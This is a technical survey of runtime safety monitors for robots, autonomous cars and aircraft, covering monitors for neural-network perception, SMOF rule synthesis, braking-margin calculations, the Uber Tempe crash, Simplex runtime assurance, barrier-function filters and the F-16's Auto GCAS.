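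Masson contrasts two ways of assessing danger. Machin and colleagues compare sensor values with fixed thresholds, sometimes after a small calculation. Feth and colleagues propose a supervisor that uses its own model of the surroundings to predict how a situation will develop and how risky it is. This supervisor can anticipate danger earlier and choose a more suitable response, but it is harder to verify because it has to represent objects and predict their movement, which is much of what the planner does. Masson considers the simpler method a better fit for a monitor that serves as the last barrier.

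### Learned perception

The trade-off is hardest to avoid when safety depends on what an object is. Ferreira and colleagues describe a car's emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle ahead. A laser detects an object and measures its distance, which is not enough to tell a pedestrian from a vehicle. If the system treats everything as a pedestrian, the car will brake hard in ordinary traffic. A camera image contains the missing information, but no simple rule about pixels can extract it.

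A monitor with its own camera and neural network would be about as complex as the perception software it checks, and as hard to specify and test. A second network may still be useful, because networks trained on the same data don't necessarily learn the same features, and a disagreement between them is a sign that something is wrong. But if neither network's training data included an overturned truck, both may well fail to recognise one.

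Researchers have therefore developed monitors that estimate whether the network's answer is likely to be wrong, without trying to find the pedestrian themselves. Ferreira and colleagues classify these monitors by where they get their data. Choosing a data source involves a similar trade-off between separation and visibility, on a smaller scale.

#### Monitoring the network's input

An input monitor examines the camera image before or while the network processes it. It may measure brightness and noise and compare them with the values in the training images. A more elaborate version uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and then reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary street scenes will usually reconstruct an unfamiliar scene badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs greatly from the original.

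Monitors that examine only the input image need no access to the perception network, so a separate team can develop them. Simple measurements of sharpness and brightness are good at detecting fog, darkness and faulty cameras, but poor at detecting a dog on the road when the network has no category for dogs, because the image is sharp and well lit. An autoencoder is more likely to detect unfamiliar scenes. Neither method can reliably find the ordinary images that the network gets wrong, because neither uses any information about the network.

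#### Monitoring its internal activations

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. One type of monitor records which units in a layer are active for the training images. During operation, it raises an alarm if a new image produces a pattern very different from those recorded. Other monitors group the training activations into clusters and measure how far a new image's activations are from the nearest cluster.

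Observing the network's internal layers gives the monitor information about how the network has interpreted the image, which the image alone doesn't contain. But it is difficult to choose which layers to observe and which method to use. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best choices vary by dataset and that there are no settled guidelines. The monitor also relies on patterns recorded from one version of the network. If engineers retrain the network, they have to record new patterns because the old ones no longer describe it.

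#### Monitoring its output

The simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence score is low. This takes almost no computing time, but a network can be confident and wrong. Ferreira and colleagues note that refined versions of the score have shown promise in detecting unusual images but appear to be worse at detecting mistakes.

Other monitors check whether a detector's outputs are consistent over time. If a pedestrian appears in one video frame, vanishes in the next and returns in the one after, this check can reveal that the detector briefly lost them. It cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector never found, because outputs that always omit the pedestrian are consistent.

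A monitor can also run several networks and measure how much they agree, or run one network repeatedly on slightly altered images. Both methods multiply the computing time, which is a serious drawback in a car that has to react within a fraction of a second.

#### Comparing it with another sensor

Zhou and colleagues, whose work Ferreira and colleagues review, used a laser scanner to check a network that labels each part of a camera image as road, building, vehicle and so on. If the network labels an area as flat road and the laser measures something a metre high there, either the label or the measurement is wrong. Ramanagopal and colleagues instead ran an object detector on images from two cameras and treated differences between the results as signs of a missed object.

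These monitors have some independent sensing, which a monitor of activations or outputs lacks. Ferreira and colleagues consider them very powerful for locating objects, but of little use for identifying those objects when the extra sensor is simple. The laser can show that the network missed an object, but not whether that object is a pedestrian.

#### How well these monitors work

Kaakai and Raffi tested an input monitor in a factory. Renault had developed a network that inspects photographs of welds on car axles, but it performed much worse when images were too dark, too bright or blurred. The monitor used simple rules to detect such images and treated the network as a black box. The French testing institute LNE evaluated the monitor on 11,000 randomly selected images.

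The monitor detected between 90% and 100% of the seriously degraded images, depending on the type of degradation. It performed worst on vertical motion blur and best on images that were too bright. Between 68% and 79% of its alarms were correct, so at least one alarm in five was false.

The share of false alarms also depends on how many images are degraded. If half the images in the blur test were degraded, the figures for vertical blur would mean that the monitor raised an alarm for about 42% of the good images. At that rate, in a factory where only one image in a hundred was blurred, about 98% of the alarms would be false. The test may have used a different share of degraded images, but the example shows why a test result cannot be applied directly to normal operation.

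The test also counted degraded images rather than wrong judgements about welds, although the network may judge a blurred photograph correctly and a sharp one incorrectly. Ferreira and colleagues criticise much of the field for this substitution, because unusual data can be safe and normal data can be dangerous. In an earlier benchmark that they cite, several monitors gave unsatisfactory results despite the good results reported in their original publications.

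Testing the complete system avoids this problem. Cofer and colleagues combined four monitors for an aircraft that a neural network steered along the ground. The monitors used several sensors, conventional image processing and input reconstruction. In simulated tests, the monitors prevented every runway departure that the network would have caused. This result is more meaningful than a count of unusual images, but it covers only the situations in the simulation.

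Engineers can narrow the monitor's task by considering which mistakes matter. Dreossi and colleagues showed that errors in a car's obstacle detection are dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. A monitor could apply strict checks in those situations and looser ones elsewhere. It can also use broader categories than the planner. If the network cannot distinguish a car from a truck, the monitor may need to establish only that the object is a vehicle. Neither measure removes the need to recognise pedestrians, but both reduce how much perception the monitor has to check.

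Even a correct alarm indicates only that the network is currently unreliable, not where any pedestrians are. The usual responses are to brake or to hand control to a person, and neither is always safe on a motorway.

### The designs compared

Designers can combine monitors with different views. Masson describes a swarm of drones in which a central decision-maker plans routes around known hazards, while each drone has its own collision avoidance for unexpected obstacles. The central component has the wider view, and the local one needs only to detect what is close. However, spreading protection over several levels may leave nobody responsible for checking the safety of the system as a whole.

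Safeguard is the only design in the table that clearly has its own hardware, software and sensors, and its task requires little more than data on position and movement. R2C and the BIP engine have the most detailed view of a robot's activities, but they have no hardware or sensors of their own.

| Design | Own hardware | Own software | Own sensors | What it can observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
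| ELEKTRA's safety bag | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Commands and the state of the railway | Withhold a command |
| RoboX's safety microcontroller | Yes | Yes | Partly | Signs of life, bumper acknowledgements, speed | Brake the motors and sound an alarm |
| KARYON's safety kernel | Yes | Yes | No | Signs of life, message timing, validity scores | Lower the level of service |
| NASA's Safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Position and movement | Warn, then cut power to the motors |
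| Kane and colleagues' bus monitor | Yes | Yes | No | Messages on the vehicle's network | Report a violation |
| R2C | No | Yes | No | Requests, reports and running activities | Reject a request or stop an activity |
| BIP engine | No | Separate rules, shared engine | No | The modules' current states and possible steps | Prevent forbidden combinations of steps |
| ROSRV | Often no | Yes | No | Messages between programs | Forward, alter or drop a message |
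| Fox and Das's guardian agent | Not specified | Separate rules | No | Proposed treatments and the patient record | Forbid or require an action |
| Haddadin and colleagues' emergency layer | Not specified | Partly | No | Joint torques and the robot's mode | Stop the arm or make it compliant |
| Bristol's Safety Protection System | No | Separate rules, shared sensor functions | No | Sensor values, their confidence and the controller's records | Slow or block an actuator |

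## How a monitor decides when to intervene

Even an independent monitor follows rules that someone has to write. LAAS-CNRS describes the usual way of writing them as ad hoc, and its researchers developed a systematic method in response.

### From a hazard to a rule

Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, in *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes*, worked out the steps for a robot that helps elderly people walk, stand up and sit down. The steps begin with HazOp-UML, the guide-word analysis that Brini and colleagues used for experimental cars. In Masson's example, an operator normally loads a map into an airport robot. Using the guide word "other than", the analyst asks what happens if the operator loads a different map. The robot might then plan a route through a prohibited zone, so the engineers write a safety invariant that the robot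 must not enter a prohibited zone.

They then check whether the monitor can observe the quantities in the invariant, in this case the distance to the zone. If it can't, it needs another sensor; otherwise they look for a safety margin. Some quantities leave no room for a margin, such as the position of an arm that a sensor reports only as folded or extended. In that case, Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues ask whether the robot could break the condition briefly without harm, which would let the monitor use a time limit instead. If not, the engineers need another mechanism, such as an interlock, or have to change the robot or how people use it. The process produced more than thirty rules for the walking aid.

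The last step is to choose an intervention. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* gives the example of a robot that must never exceed 3 metres per second, the speed at which its designers consider harm inevitable. The monitor applies the emergency brake when the robot exceeds 2 metres per second. Speeds between the two limits are "warning states", and speeds above the upper limit are "catastrophic states", which the method treats as irreversible. Every path to a catastrophic state must pass through a warning state, as with Gorski and Nowicki's danger zone.

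An intervention can be an action or an inhibition. An action, such as braking, changes what the robot is doing. An inhibition prevents a change, for example by locking the wheels of a stationary robot.

### How large the margin has to be

For a robot driving towards a stationary obstacle, the monitor has to act at this distance or earlier:

trigger distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration) + sensor error

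The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes begin to work. The second is the braking distance, and the third allows for an obstacle that is closer than the sensor reports. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, its monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to react, it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and its scanner can be wrong by 0.1 metres. The trigger distance is then 0.3 + 1.125 + 0.1 = 1.525 metres.

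| Change from the example | Trigger distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.525 m |
| Sensor error of 0.3 m instead of 0.1 m | 1.725 m |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s instead of 0.2 s | 1.975 m |
| Deceleration of 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² | 2.650 m |
| Speed of 0.75 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s | 0.531 m |

A wider margin makes the monitor less permissive. If someone is packing boxes 1.6 metres from the robot's route, the robot in the original example can drive past. With the coarser sensor or the longer delay, it stops every time, even though the person is in no more danger.

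The formula gives the distance at which the robot can just avoid touching the obstacle. If the invariant requires it to stay half a metre away, the monitor has to act half a metre earlier. People also move, so the engineers of Masson's airport robot allowed for a pedestrian walking at about 5 kilometres per hour. A person walking towards the warehouse robot at that speed covers about 2.4 metres in the 1.7 seconds it needs to stop, including the reaction time. The trigger distance would then be about 3.9 metres, more than twice the original figure.

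All these values have to be worst cases. The deceleration, for example, must be one the robot can achieve with a full load on the steepest slope it will meet. Engineers who use one fixed trigger distance have to choose it for the highest speed, so a robot at half speed stops about a metre earlier than necessary. A monitor can avoid this by calculating the distance from the measured speed, but it then depends on that measurement. If the wheel sensor reports half the true speed, the monitor acts a metre too late.

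### SMOF: searching for rules with a model checker

The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), developed at LAAS-CNRS, automates the choice of interventions. It takes one safety invariant at a time and searches for a set of rules, called a strategy, that enforces the invariant without restricting the robot too much.

The main example is a factory robot from the German company KUKA, with an arm on a mobile platform. The platform's distance sensor does not protect the arm, so an extended arm could hit someone while the robot drives. The invariant is that the arm must not be extended when the platform moves faster than a set limit.

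SMOF divides each quantity into a few ranges. The speed can be low, within the margin just below the limit, or above the limit, and the arm is either folded or extended. This gives six states, one of which is catastrophic. By default, the model allows the robot to move from any state to any other, and the engineers then remove changes that are physically impossible, such as a jump from low speed to above the limit. They don't assume that the control software behaves sensibly.

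The tool marks every state one step away from the catastrophic state as a warning state. One example is driving within the margin with the arm folded, because the robot might extend its arm and speed up in the same step.

#### Safety and permissiveness

NuSMV, the model checker that SMOF uses, accepts requirements in a formal logic. In this logic, AG means that something holds in every state the system can reach, and EF means that the system can eventually reach a state where something holds. If *s* stands for any state that is not catastrophic, the requirements are:

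- Safety: AG (not catastrophic)
- Universal permissiveness: AG (EF *s*), for every *s*
- Simple permissiveness: EF *s*, for every *s*

Universal permissiveness means that the robot can reach every harmless state, whatever it has done before. Simple permissiveness requires only that it can reach those states from its starting state, so an intervention may leave it stuck. A monitor that forbids all movement fails both requirements.

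#### Why braking alone was not enough

At first, the monitor of the KUKA robot could only brake. Braking whenever the speed enters the margin is safe because the robot never exceeds the limit. But it also prevents the robot from driving fast with its arm folded, even though that is harmless. SMOF therefore found no strategy that met both requirements.

Masson describes how a second intervention, which prevents a folded arm from extending, solved the problem:

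| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No intervention | No intervention |
| Within the margin | Keep the arm folded | Brake |
| Above the limit | Keep the arm folded | Catastrophic state |

The robot can now drive fast with its arm folded or slowly with its arm extended. However, the engineers must make the added arm lock as reliable as the brakes. They could instead have accepted the lower speed, if the robot could do its work that way. LAAS-CNRS later extended SMOF so that designers can specify which abilities the robot needs, because requiring the robot to be able to reach every harmless state often rules out every solution.

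#### The search

With two interventions, the monitor has up to four options in each warning state: neither, either one, or both. Three warning states therefore give up to 64 candidate strategies. SMOF arranges these in a tree and chooses the interventions for one warning state at a time. It uses NuSMV to check the partial strategies and abandons a branch when the result shows it isn't worth exploring.

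A step in the model has no fixed length, so NuSMV cannot check whether the brakes work in time. The engineers have to guarantee this by making the margin large enough, so the proof of safety depends on their braking calculation being correct. The model treats braking as effective only if the speed has just entered the margin, because a speed that has been there for a while may already be just below the limit.

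After finding a strategy for each invariant, engineers combine the models and check for conflicts, such as one rule braking while another accelerates. They also recheck permissiveness, because an intervention for one invariant can make states in another model unreachable.

### The airport robot

The French company Sterela was developing the airport robot to measure the brightness of runway lights, a job that people do between about one and four in the morning. The robot carries a light sensor on a support at its side and moves it 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. An operator supervises from the end of the runway but cannot see the robot.

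The hazard analysis covered 1,623 possible deviations from normal use. Only 97 had harmful consequences, and the researchers grouped these into ten hazards. The monitor could address four: excessive speed, being unable to clear the runway, entering a prohibited zone and hitting an obstacle. Operating rules covered five of the others, and the robot's mechanical design covered the last.

The speed rule was straightforward, but the prohibited zones were harder because the only available intervention was a full stop, which leaves the robot near the zone and unable to drive away. This violates universal permissiveness, so SMOF found no solution until Masson required only simple permissiveness. After such a stop, somebody has to move the robot before it can continue.

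#### Working next to obstacles

Collisions were much harder to handle because the robot has to work close to objects it must not hit. A monitor that stopped it near every obstacle would never let it measure a lamp. The robot's two laser scanners also couldn't distinguish a lamp from a person's legs, so the design needed a third scanner, mounted higher on the sensor support. If a lower scanner detects something the higher one doesn't, the object is low enough to pass under the support.

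The monitor also needed a second intervention. It stops the robot for tall obstacles, but for low ones it only prevents the robot from moving further towards the side with the lamps. This works only if low obstacles stay still, as lamps do but small animals don't.

Masson first modelled one obstacle as a single point. This model had 16 warning states, and SMOF found a strategy that was both safe and permissive. But real obstacles have size, and a robot can meet several at once, so in a second model Masson divided the robot and its surroundings into five zones. Any number of these zones could be occupied, which raised the number of warning states to 94.

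The synthesis failed in this case. With two interventions, 16 warning states allow at most about 4 billion strategies, but 94 allow up to about 4 × 10⁵⁶. The more thorough search did not finish in a realistic time. A faster version finished in four minutes but found no strategy, because it discards too many candidates when an intervention, such as the full stop, depends on the previous state.

Masson found a solution by writing a strategy by hand, based on the one for the simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive. Checking a single strategy is far easier than searching through all of them. The strategy sometimes applies both interventions at once, because the robot can be too close to a lamp for a full stop alone to work in time.

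The four strategies did not conflict with one another. The study also added a scanner and a steering restriction to the robot's design. Such changes are easier to make before a company has built the final machine. The results concern a model, so they don't show how often the monitor would stop the robot unnecessarily on a real runway.

### When the rules are wrong

A monitor is only as good as its rules and the assumptions behind them. The KUKA robot, for example, sometimes carries boxes on its platform and must then drive more slowly so that they don't slide off. The monitor could brake but could not control whether a box was there, and the first search found no acceptable strategy. The researchers then assumed that only the robot's arm puts boxes on the platform. This let the monitor use the gripper as well, and the search returned 32 strategies. But *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous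 Systems using Model-checking* acknowledges that these strategies don't cover a worker who ignores the instructions and puts a box there by hand. The airport robot's trigger distance similarly relies on a rule that keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot is working. If a service vehicle drives onto the runway anyway, the margin is too small.

Engineers can also weaken an invariant because the monitor cannot enforce it. The KUKA robot was not supposed to tilt an open box of parts too far, but its monitor could not prevent an already tilted gripper from picking up a box. One solution was to apply the rule only outside the storage area, where parts would fall from a greater height. The other was to preserve the original rule by adding an intervention that keeps a tilted gripper from closing.

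Mistakes can also occur after the search. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, a set of presentation slides by Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), shows a strategy for the KUKA arm with the two interventions swapped. The strategy brakes when the arm is folded and tries to lock the arm when it is already extended, so the robot could still exceed the speed limit with its arm out. This is presumably an error in the slides, since the model checker would reject such a strategy, but a programmer could make the same mistake when copying rules into a monitor.

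Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) argue in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* that automatically generated supervisors still need rigorous testing, because the rules pass through several levels of abstraction, formal languages and tools before they reach the robot, and an error can arise at each transition. Their tests compare the final code with the behaviour the engineers selected, so they cannot reveal whether that behaviour was the wrong choice.

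The objection is therefore correct, but it is not a reason to omit the monitor. The control software also relies on assumptions about boxes and vehicles, and those are much harder to find than the assumptions in a short list of rules. As the list grows, its assumptions become harder to find too. Even for the model with a single obstacle, SMOF printed definitions of 16 warning states, which Masson condensed by hand into two readable rules.

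### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can create a hazard, both for someone a robot has pinned against a wall and for a person leaning on the walking aid, who could fall if it braked abruptly. Masson cites Alexander and colleagues' example of two rules for a car that each seem reasonable: brake when the car ahead is too close, and accelerate when the car behind is too close. If both cars are too close, the rules conflict, and neither response is clearly safe.

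Sterela's robot is dangerous even when stopped if an aircraft has to make an emergency landing on the runway. The engineers first planned for the robot to drive off the runway by itself. The hazard analysis showed that they would then have to certify everything it needs for the drive, including its navigation and battery. They chose instead to make its position reports highly reliable, so that the operator can find it in the dark and remove it. If the robot loses communication, the monitor stops it immediately so that it stays where the operator last located it.

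Kane and Koopman suggest trying a gentle stop first and using a hard stop only if the gentle one fails. The control software carries out the gentle stop, so it is unavailable if that software has failed. The hard stop is more reliable but takes less account of the surroundings. Where no stop is safe, the monitor must be able to switch to something else, such as a simpler controller that can keep the machine moving.

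### Who controls the brakes: the Tempe crash

A monitor with suitable rules is still useless if it cannot apply the brakes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed it in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

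Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, switching instead between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour (69 kilometres per hour).

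The system still did not brake. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. In the braking formula, this second counts as reaction time and adds about 19 metres to the trigger distance. Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. If braking at that limit could not prevent a collision, the system would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as possible to reduce the impact.

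The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed almost 27 metres to stop. At the 9 that the police considered possible on that road, it would have needed about 21 metres, so only immediate full braking could have stopped it in time.

The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

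#### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's system took control. Uber initially said this was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary report, as reported by Fortune (2018). The final report gives two more specific reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritize their commands if both systems tried to brake.

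Uber's concern about unnecessary braking was reasonable. In the previous 18 months, its test vehicles had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms, but they show that a car that brakes without reason risks being hit from behind. However, Uber had switched off Volvo's system without replacing all its functions.

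#### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on. Because Herzberg's exact movements were uncertain, it ran 20 variations of her walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even when the driver didn't react, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because it slowed down enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour).

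These results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, although it was night. According to the NTSB, the system could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 miles per hour, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. The system could also slow the car by at most 28 miles per hour for a pedestrian, which would not have brought it below 10. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The evidence therefore supports the NTSB's conclusion that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

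When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority. It had also removed the one-second delay and allowed its own system to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

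## Monitors that hand control to a simpler controller

Emergency braking suited the situation in Tempe, where a pedestrian was in front of the car. But Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, warn that stopping can be risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. An aeroplane can't stop in the air. After a failure, both kinds of vehicle need a controller that can keep steering until they reach a safe state, such as stopped on the hard shoulder for a car or level flight at a safe height for an aircraft.

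### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs two controllers. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, runs the vehicle in normal operation and doesn't have to be trusted. A backup controller only has to keep the vehicle safe, and is usually simple enough to verify. Decision logic normally forwards the advanced controller's commands, but switches to the backup before the vehicle reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover.

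Suppose a neural network flies a small survey aeroplane along a hillside, and the backup controller can only level the wings and climb. If the network turns towards the hill, the decision logic lets it continue as long as a climb would still clear the summit. The backup takes over just before a climb would no longer clear it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one form of runtime assurance, its term for mechanisms that check a controller's commands during operation and replace or modify the unsafe ones. The mechanism doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can install a newer neural network without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller. If the network keeps turning towards the hill, the monitor will keep the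 aeroplane safe, but the aeroplane will never finish its survey.

Designers must also decide when the advanced controller gets control back. An "unlatched" monitor returns it as soon as the vehicle is out of danger. The advanced controller may then take the vehicle straight back towards the safety limit, and the rapid switching that follows can wear out the actuators. A "latched" monitor keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person giving approval.

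### The recoverable set

A vehicle can satisfy every safety invariant now and still be certain to violate one soon, whatever its controller does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour.

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle within its safety invariants from then on. A backup that can steer as well as brake makes this set larger, because it can keep a car safe in some states where braking alone would fail. The monitor can then leave the advanced controller more freedom.

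Engineers can calculate the set of recoverable states in advance and store it as a formula, which makes the check during operation very fast. For a vehicle with many variables, however, the calculation is very difficult and usually leaves out many recoverable states, so the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary.

The alternative is to simulate the backup during operation. In each cycle, the monitor:

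1. calculates the state that the advanced controller's command would lead to;
2. simulates the backup controller from that state for a fixed time;
3. accepts the command if the simulated vehicle breaks no invariant on the way and ends in a state that engineers already know to be safe.

A car's known safe state may be standing still in a suitable place, an aeroplane's may be circling in clear airspace, and a spacecraft's may be staying in an orbit away from other objects.

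If the check fails, the monitor rejects the command and uses the backup. It can still do so because the vehicle's current state passed the same check one cycle earlier. Even the backup can therefore be unverified software. If it fails to find a new plan for reaching safety, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed the check.

The prediction is the weak point. Simulating further ahead can show that more states are recoverable, but it makes the prediction more sensitive to sensor noise and model errors. The simulation also checks only a finite number of moments, so engineers need either short time steps or an extra margin to cover what happens in between.

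### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command, even when a small correction would be enough. Runtime assurance can instead filter the command, changing it only as far as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues explain the method with a vehicle approaching a wall, for which the condition is:

h = distance − speed² / (2 × deceleration) ≥ 0

The second term is the braking distance, so h is how far from the wall the car would stop if it braked fully from now on. In practice engineers also subtract allowances for reaction time and sensor error, as they do for a trigger distance.

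At a constant speed of 20 metres per second, h shrinks by 20 metres every second. Under full braking, h stays the same because the braking distance and the distance to the wall shrink at the same rate. A filter can therefore stop h from falling further, provided it acts before h is negative.

The filter doesn't wait until h reaches zero. It enforces a barrier condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

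Here k is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller h becomes, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. Working out how h changes with the car's acceleration turns this into a limit on the command:

acceleration ≤ deceleration × (k × h / speed − 1)

The table shows the limit for a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Every row assumes this speed, although a car that had already begun to brake would be slower by the later rows.

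| Distance to the wall | h | Limit if k = 1 per second | Limit if k = 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | Accelerate at up to 8 m/s² | Hold speed |
| 45 m | 20 m | Hold speed | Brake at 4 m/s² or more |
| 35 m | 10 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or more | Brake at 6 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 m | Brake at 8 m/s² | Brake at 8 m/s² |

Suppose k is 1 and the car is 35 metres from the wall. If the planner commands braking at 5 metres per second squared, the filter doesn't change the command. If the planner commands a constant speed, the filter commands braking at 4 instead, the nearest permitted value. A smaller k gives a gentler ride but restricts the planner sooner. A simple switch would do nothing until h was close to zero and then brake as hard as possible.

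When a vehicle has several invariants, each one adds a limit of this kind. In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command that satisfies all the limits and is closest to the planner's command.

The guarantee holds only if such a command always exists, which depends on a good choice of h. Distance alone would not work for the car, because the brakes change the speed at once but the distance only later, so the car could have plenty of distance left and already be unable to stop. The deceleration assumed in h must also be one the car can achieve. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A filter that assumes 8 metres per second squared still computes a positive h at 45 metres, when a collision is already unavoidable.

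### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a runtime assurance system on American fighter jets, monitors aircraft flown by human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

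According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored terrain map to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre. The manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull at five times the force of gravity. It begins when the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, and ends as soon as the system determines that the aircraft will clear the ground. In the terms used above, Auto GCAS is a latched Simplex system that simulates its backup.

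#### Where it runs

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* describes Auto GCAS as a software update. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force approved it for F-15s and F-16s with compatible digital computers. Unlike NASA's Safeguard, Auto GCAS therefore doesn't need a separate computer.

This matters less than on a drone, because Auto GCAS monitors a human pilot. Whatever makes a pilot faint or lose their bearings is unlikely to affect the software. But a navigation fault could give both the pilot and Auto GCAS wrong information, and if the system has wrong data about which way is up, its recovery maneuver could even fly the aircraft into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed.

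The microcontroller on the RoboX tour guides did the opposite and stopped the robot when a signal was missing. This suits a tour guide because a stopped robot is normally safe. Leaving Auto GCAS inactive suits a piloted aircraft because a false pull-up can be dangerous and there is usually a conscious pilot to fly. An aircraft without a pilot would need a second source of navigation data, because nothing else would prevent a crash while Auto GCAS was inactive.

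#### How it avoids nuisance activations

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

A 1995 study tested when an intervention counts as a nuisance by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the same manoeuvre would have scraped the ground. They set the nuisance threshold at 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention isn't a nuisance. The student's aircraft was losing more than 900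 feet per second on average, so in such a dive 1.5 seconds is at least 1,350 feet.

This criterion resolves the conflict between safety and permissiveness unusually clearly, but it requires skilled people for comparison. For a learned controller, engineers would have to decide for themselves how close to the ground flying is justified.

Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off. The system doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft has to be close to the ground or to another aircraft. The designers accepted these gaps in protection so that pilots would leave the system switched on.

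#### The record so far

Development testing of Auto GCAS covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, and by 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software. In the latest count, Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the figures on 2 December 2026, along with Israel's decision to install the system on its own F-16s.

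The figures come from the manufacturer, but they have a firmer basis than ELEKTRA's accident-free years. Auto GCAS records data about every activation, so investigators can examine what the aircraft was doing and whether the pilot was responding. A video from the cockpit display in the 2016 case is public.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM F3269 was the first standard from ASTM International, an American standards organisation, for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a way to certify an aircraft with an advanced controller that engineers can't verify to existing standards, provided they thoroughly verify the monitor, decision logic and backup controllers around it. The first edition followed the Simplex architecture, and the second also allows filters.

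The standard includes designs with several backups, which it calls recovery functions. A drone might have separate ones for avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and staying out of prohibited zones. Each is fairly easy to verify on its own, but two may have to act at once. If the drone is about to hit a hill beside a prohibited zone, the quickest way past the hill may lead into the zone.

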